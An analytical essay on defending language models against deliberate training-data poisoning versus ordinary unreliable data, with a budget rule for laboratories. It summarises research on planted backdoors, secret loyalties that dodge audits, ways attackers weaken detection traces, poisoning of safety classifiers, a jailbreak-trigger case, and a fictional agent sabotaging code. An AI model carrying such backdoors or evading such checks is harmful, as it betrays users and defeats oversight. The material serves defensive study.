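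Comparing the model's activations before and after training can help make that connection. Six of the 33 models Minder and colleagues studied showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. For three of the six, the agent reliably detected the bad training data or the odd behaviour without asking the model any questions. For one model trained on risky financial advice, it identified speculative investing as the subject and noted that the risk-seeking extended beyond finance.

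Because the method makes a model write text like its fine-tuning data, a developer could then search the dataset for similar passages to find the documents responsible. Minder and colleagues measured that similarity across whole datasets but did not try to pick out individual bad documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues came closer to doing this for backdoors. They matched the text that 12 poisoned models leaked against the training examples, and the examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

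*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* links the general bad behaviour to internal features that represent a kind of character. A developer could also check which training examples activate those features most strongly and review them first. This might flag dangerous advice from a careless writer as readily as the same advice from an attacker. It would help less with a harmless-looking error, such as a wrong date, that doesn't resemble bad character. Draganov and colleagues recommend analysing the concepts that training data encourages, because their own poison got past every filter that examined the text.

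### One detector for attacks and other faults

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, come closest to testing planted backdoors and other faults with the same method. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect model normally processes text, but its training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and look for the groups where the models still differ most.

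In eight models with planted backdoors, the difference on triggered prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. Prompts on subjects close to a trigger often stood out too, which could help an investigator find the trigger.

The method did worse on two publicly released Chinese models that may avoid politically sensitive subjects. On prompts about those subjects, the difference was 5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 and less than 1 for DeepSeek. For DeepSeek, neither of the two relevant groups of prompts scored in the top ten.

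This supports the idea that a planted backdoor leaves a clearer trace, but it doesn't cleanly compare attacks with accidents. The researchers made four of the backdoors themselves, and the censorship may have been deliberate, though Haselhorst and colleagues say their method can't establish whether it was. Separately trained models also tend to handle sensitive questions differently, so a gap could appear between two models even if neither has any hidden behaviour.

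An attacker can reduce the trace, which could make the backdoor somewhat harder to detect, but the backdoor then works less often. Training one backdoor to keep its activations close to those of the clean model lowered its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the most closely related group of prompts dropped from first place to 31st.

The method can't detect a slant that affects ordinary prompts, because the copy would learn the slant too and the difference would disappear. Asking questions has the opposite weakness, since it can reveal a constant slant but usually misses a backdoor.

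The methods also differ in what a tester needs.

| Method | Model's weights | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 probes | Yes | No | No, but a prompt must contain it |
| Shared internal features | Yes | Yes, plus one known backdoor | Not for the new backdoor |
| Trigger reconstruction | Yes | No | No, if the trigger is a fixed phrase |
| Before-and-after comparison | Yes, for both versions | The version before fine-tuning | No |
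| Imitation by a clean model | Yes | Yes | No, but test prompts must come close to it |
| Distance from reference models | Yes | Several, clean and poisoned | No |
| Audit by another model | No | No, though one helps | A good guess at the setting |

Customers and outside testers usually can't see a model's weights, so ordinary error and slant are easier for them to detect than a backdoor. A developer who has the weights and a related model without the backdoor may find the backdoor easier to detect, provided that fine-tuning installed it and its effect is sharp. Planted data with a constant effect is about as easy to detect as ordinary error, because a model that always praises one company will do so under questioning whether the cause was a campaign or a lopsided dataset.

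Backdoors planted during pretraining, like those of Hu and colleagues, are harder to detect, even for the developer. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would not isolate the poison, because the earlier version already contains it. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. Having a clean model imitate the suspect one could work in principle, but the clean model would need training data without the same poison, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

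## Where frontier laboratories should put defensive effort

A backdoor planted during pretraining can be harder to catch than an ordinary error, but that alone doesn't make detecting backdoors the better use of a laboratory's money. When detection is harder, more attacks get through and the expected damage rises, but each dollar spent on detection may achieve less. If no detector works at any price, the laboratory should spend the money on another defence, such as limits on who can alter the data.

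### A rule for the next dollar

A simple rule separates these effects:

value of extra effort = chance of the event × loss if it happens × share of that product removed per unit spent.

The rule applies to the next dollar, not the whole budget. A laboratory should keep moving money to the defence where the next dollar has more value, until diminishing returns make that value equal for both.

The figures below are invented. They describe a laboratory with $1 million left to spend this year.

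| | Poison | Unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm this year | 1% | 100% |
| Loss if it happens | $2 billion | $300 million |
| Expected loss | $20 million | $300 million |
| Share removed by the next $1 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Value of spending it | $1 million | $600,000 |

In this example, unreliable data causes 15 times the expected loss that poisoning does, but the same money prevents more loss when spent against poisoning. This is because the example assumes that the laboratory has already taken most of the cheap steps to improve data quality but few of those against attackers.

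The answer reverses if the chance of a successful attack is below 0.6%. At 0.1%, the $1 million spent on defending against poison prevents $100,000 of expected loss, and at 3% it prevents $3 million. The answer also reverses if the quality spending has twice the effect, 0.4% instead of 0.2%. A laboratory can estimate that effect by trying a new filter and measuring the result, but it has very little evidence about the chance of an attack. In *Data poisoning*, the security company Vectra AI found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any analyst or survey source it checked.

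### Why poison might come first

Poisoning can cause large losses because an attacker can choose when and where the damage happens. Careless errors in training data affect different users at different times, but a backdoor can stay dormant until thousands of companies depend on the model, then affect only the chosen victims.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a data poisoning attack in 2028. Intelligence officers learn how a company filters its data, then plant text that passes the filters. The coding agent trained on this text adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American software. The company discovers this nine months later. By then, nobody can separate the sabotaged code from the rest, so governments and businesses have to rewrite years of work.

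The scenario is fictional, and it assumes that poisoned web data can plant a subtle and selective behaviour. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a behaviour, but it was much cruder. Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe pretraining attacks as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control which documents survive filtering or what the model learns from them. Still, the scenario shows why the total loss might far exceed the harm from the individual bad answers.

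Attackers can also adapt. Koh et al. and Qi et al. designed poison to evade known defences, whereas a careless writer has no reason to study a filter. Publishing a detector may therefore make it less useful against poison, but not against ordinary errors. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They concede that this slows the work and could make the filters worse.

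Commercial incentives may also leave the defence underfunded. Banerjee and Aarne compare secret or unauthorised changes to a model with service outages. An outage costs a company revenue immediately, so companies pay to prevent them. A dormant backdoor costs nothing until someone uses it, and customers can't easily tell which models are clean. Companies have reputations to protect, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the market alone will fund the necessary research.

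In the invented example, suppose the laboratory would bear only $400 million of the $2 billion loss, and its customers and the public would bear the rest. Spending the million on defending against poison would then be worth $200,000 to the laboratory, less than the $600,000 from improving quality, so choosing quality would make commercial sense. But defending against poison would still be worth $1 million to the laboratory, its customers and the public combined, which is an argument for public money or regulation.

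Concealment matters most for secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling its users, operators or auditors (Kwon et al., 2026, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*). Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a company states openly, but a secret one is designed to escape all three.

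The summary *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies a model's secret loyalties by when the model acts and what it does. At one extreme, a fixed cue produces a fixed action, as in an ordinary backdoor. At the other, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides how to help its hidden beneficiary.

Researchers have built some of the narrower kinds. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit a chosen politician. The models behaved normally in other conversations. According to Kwon and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from clean ones under realistic conditions. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general structure.

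Kwon and colleagues also warn that an attacker could poison the systems meant to catch bad behaviour. They cite an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier's general performance fell so little that ordinary adversarial testing could miss the change. A laboratory that relies on a safety classifier has to protect the classifier's training data too.

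A backdoor can do more harm in a coding agent than in a chatbot without tools, because the agent can act on a bad output immediately, while the chatbot can only produce text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) warns that attacks on the supply chain for later training can hijack these agents. A poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer.

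### Why an attack might be unlikely

Banerjee and Aarne expect some criminals to make more money from ransomware and data theft than from poisoning a frontier model, which requires more skill and has a less certain result. They consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups, and add that AI systems might one day tamper with their successors. A state that wants influence may accept an uncertain result, but it also risks retaliation.

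The most ambitious attacks may not be possible yet. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods can create a model that judges for itself when to serve a hidden beneficiary. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that later training could remove a loyalty unless the attacker also made the model resist change. According to the post, attackers will probably wait until AI systems can do most AI research, then use those systems to plant a loyalty that each model passes on to the next.

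If that prediction is right, a laboratory would do better to log the instructions given to its internal AI researcher and restrict who can start or change a training run than to spend money on web filters. The post's main suspects are company leaders and states with people inside the laboratories, and both would act through such instructions.

The post also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that no one intended. Some of its reasons also distinguish deliberate poison from ordinary bad data. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may deter an attacker, but not a careless writer who doesn't know about the laboratory. Auditors can test for loyalty to likely beneficiaries. The post estimates about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training counts.

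Comparing models from several companies may also help, because one attacker is unlikely to have insiders at all of them. This check is weaker for ordinary web errors and for poison on public pages, because companies collect many of the same pages and their models can share the resulting mistakes.

### Reported attacks on deployed models

The best-known claim of real poisoning concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a request mentioning Pliny's online name made R1 ignore its safety rules, even though R1 did not search the internet. Pliny had published on GitHub a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to break their rules. Figueroa and Pliny infer that R1 had been trained on the collection. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as an established attack.

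The explanation is plausible, but Figueroa and Pliny cite no confirmation from DeepSeek and no comparison with a model trained without the collection. R1 might have learned about Pliny's reputation from other pages and responded accordingly. Even if R1 did train on the collection, that would be poisoning in the strict sense only if Pliny published the prompts to change future models, and people also publish jailbreaks for others to use.

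Other reported cases involve live search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who made up a web article about journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated its claims within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, since 24 hours is too short for it to have entered a new model's training data. DuckDuckGo's false answer about President Trump, which AdNews linked to an activist group, also came from search results.

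Security reports often use "poisoned" for ordinary malicious software too. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a toolkit for building agents. The releases stole login credentials when Python started, regardless of what data any model had been trained on. Vectra AI cites malware in a popular model repository as evidence that poisoning is no longer theoretical, but such malware doesn't show that anyone changed a model's behaviour through its training data.

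A suspicious slant in a deployed model is not enough to show that someone poisoned its data. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering politically sensitive questions. According to Kwon and colleagues, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. An outside auditor could have mistaken the behavior for a deliberately planted loyalty.

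None of these cases establishes that an outsider poisoned the training data of a deployed frontier model. But confirmed cases are a poor measure of how common attacks are. Reese and colleagues point out that hidden backdoors remain dormant during normal testing, so victims of a good one may have nothing to report. If investigators found only one in ten successful attacks, there would be a 59% chance that none of five attacks in a year was confirmed. The lack of clear cases is a reason to doubt that attacks are common, but it doesn't give a precise estimate to use in the rule.

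### Why ordinary bad data might come first

Every large web corpus contains unreliable data, which can affect anyone who asks about a subject it covers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers a billion questions a day and ordinary unreliable training data spoils one answer in 10,000. Users then get 100,000 bad answers a day. A backdoor that fires on one question in a billion produces one bad answer a day, which would have to do 100,000 times as much harm as the average ordinary error to match their total harm. An answer that opens a bank's computer system to an attacker could conceivably do that much harm, but a page of gibberish could not.

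Users encounter wrong answers far more often than confirmed poisoning. Cleaner training data could not fix all of these errors, because a model can also give a wrong answer by misreading a source or inventing a fact.

Some faults are also easier to find than to repair. Banerjee and Aarne call constant political bias straightforward to detect, but tracing it to particular documents among trillions of tokens is difficult. Further training may suppress its obvious forms and leave subtler ones, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

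The main objection to spending more on data quality is that laboratories already filter heavily, because better data usually makes a better product. The results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that another general quality filter might achieve little or even remove useful text.

This objection is less convincing for errors that standard tests don't measure, such as the false medical claims in Alber and colleagues' study. A company that rewards its data team for higher scores might never pay to find such errors. Specialist medicine, local law and less widely used languages may be neglected in the same way, so extra spending there could achieve more than the hypothetical 0.2%.

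### Defences against both threats

Laboratories can avoid part of this choice because some measures work whatever the motive.

| Measure | Use against poison | Use against unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Trace planted documents to an account or supplier | Trace errors to a careless source |
| Limits on sources | Close routes that outsiders can use | Remove sources with many errors |
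| Data attribution | Find documents behind a known backdoor | Find documents behind a wrong answer |
| Audits of the model | Expose constant effects and some backdoors | Expose errors and slant |
| Fact checks on narrow subjects | Catch planted false claims | Catch honest mistakes |
| Secret filters and insider controls | Make evasion and tampering harder | Little direct use |
| Checks for wrong labels | Catch some crude attacks | Catch many ordinary mistakes |

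Provenance records need more detail than a list of websites to be useful. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of each web document, which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, and every change or filter applied to the data. An investigator could then find out whether a bad passage came from the original page or a faulty processing step, and whether other documents from the same source have the same problem.

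Data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Doing this for every behaviour would be extremely difficult. Banerjee and Aarne think it would be easier to start with one known fault and search for the examples responsible. A laboratory could use the same tool to trace insecure code or a wrong drug dose, without knowing in advance whether either fault was deliberate.

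Excluding open comment sections would close the route that Graf and colleagues studied and remove some careless writing. It could also bias the data by reducing the share of text from people who rarely publish articles. A laboratory that limits its sources should measure whose writing it loses as well as how many bad documents it removes.

Some model audits don't help with ordinary errors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, small computing units inside the model. Frontier AI agents could detect the unusual edits. But this attack changes the finished model directly, while poisoned data and honest mistakes may not cause changes concentrated in so few neurons.

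Limits on a deployed agent can reduce the harm from both deliberately poisoned and ordinary unreliable data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend isolating potentially unsafe systems, restricting their tasks and monitoring what they do. For example, requiring approval before an agent deletes a database can prevent the deletion whether a backdoor or a simple mistake prompted it. An approval rule gives less protection against a subtly false answer that a person accepts and acts on.

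The invented budget shows the advantage of a shared defence. Suppose that spending the $1 million on provenance would remove 4% of the expected loss from poison and 0.15% of the loss from unreliable data. Its value would be

$20 million × 0.04 + $300 million × 0.0015 = $1.25 million.

This is more than either of the original options, even though provenance does less against each threat than the measure designed for that threat. Provenance remains the best option if the chance of an attack is between about 0.2% and 2.2%. Shared defences are particularly attractive when nobody knows that chance well. If provenance were much less effective than assumed here, a specialised defence could be the better choice.

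### Official guidance and company practice

The 2025 guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the Australian Signals Directorate and others supports this combined approach. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking provenance and verifying that nobody has altered stored data. Digital signatures can help with the last task, but a signature on a false document only proves that the document hasn't changed since someone signed it. The guidance is voluntary, as is the US standards institute's attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The taxonomy can help a security team choose defences against poisoning, but it doesn't cover flaws that arise without an adversary, so it can't show the team how to divide a budget between the two threats.

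The European Union's AI Act addresses both deliberate poisoning and ordinary unreliable data in its rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and lending. Article 10 requires training data to be suitable, representative and as free of errors as possible, and to be checked for harmful bias. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A frontier model isn't subject to these articles just because it is powerful.

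Companies have publicly described parts of their practice. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra lists broad types of source, and He and colleagues describe several rounds of filtering for Meta's Llama models. Banerjee and Aarne report that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to test their own models for political bias. They also write that developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record its performance, which makes crude damage easy to spot. These accounts don't show how much any company spends on countering poison compared with ordinary errors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses doubt that frontier laboratories have the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place.

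### Dividing money between training stages

In pretraining, most of the extra money should probably go to defences that work against both poison and ordinary error, such as provenance, source limits and fact checks on dangerous subjects, because the web can supply poison along with a much larger amount of ordinary error.

Better filters can still make attacks more expensive. If an attack needs 250 documents to survive and a filter catches a share D of them, the attacker must plant about

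250 / (1 − D).

The attacker would need 25,000 documents at a detection rate of 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. By the same reasoning, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that poisoning a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens would take about 287 million tokens at a 99.9% detection rate, or 0.00029% of the data. They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter leaves room for an attack. But a small improvement in the filter can also multiply the attacker's work by ten, though an attacker who finds a blind spot in the filter avoids most of this extra work.

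Fine-tuning data deserves more protection against deliberate tampering, because a few examples can have a large effect and the people who supply them often have privileged access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that laboratories check this data less carefully than web text, although He and colleagues describe close supervision at Meta. At a minute each, one person could read 10,000 examples in about 167 hours. Reading would catch many errors and openly harmful examples but could miss the subtle preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted. Laboratories should therefore also log every change and require a second person to approve it.

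Feedback from users is an exception, because outsiders can supply it without working at the laboratory or stealing a password. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers might repeatedly rate biased answers positively. Honest users with similar opinions could produce the same slant, so even when a laboratory doesn't suspect an attack, it should limit the influence of any one group of accounts and check whose preferences the data represents.

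Data and models bought from others need a different division of effort again. A laboratory can't supervise the supplier's staff, but it can refuse to buy without records of who made the data and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest records of custody or cryptographic evidence, though they think both need more research. The buyer can also audit a random sample for ordinary errors and make the supplier pay for corrections, which gives the supplier a reason to improve quality that anonymous web publishers don't have.

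Security checks on these purchases should cover both software and model behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from poisoning of the model itself. Malware scanners are the first defence against hidden code, but a model whose files contain no malicious code can still have a backdoor.

A compromised model can also pass on its behaviour through synthetic data used to train another model. Some traits can spread through text that appears unrelated to them, especially when the two models share the same starting point. Banerjee and Aarne recommend particular suspicion of text generated by the model being trained or by a closely related model. An unintended bias could spread in the same way, so the laboratory should test the model that generates the data before checking millions of its outputs.
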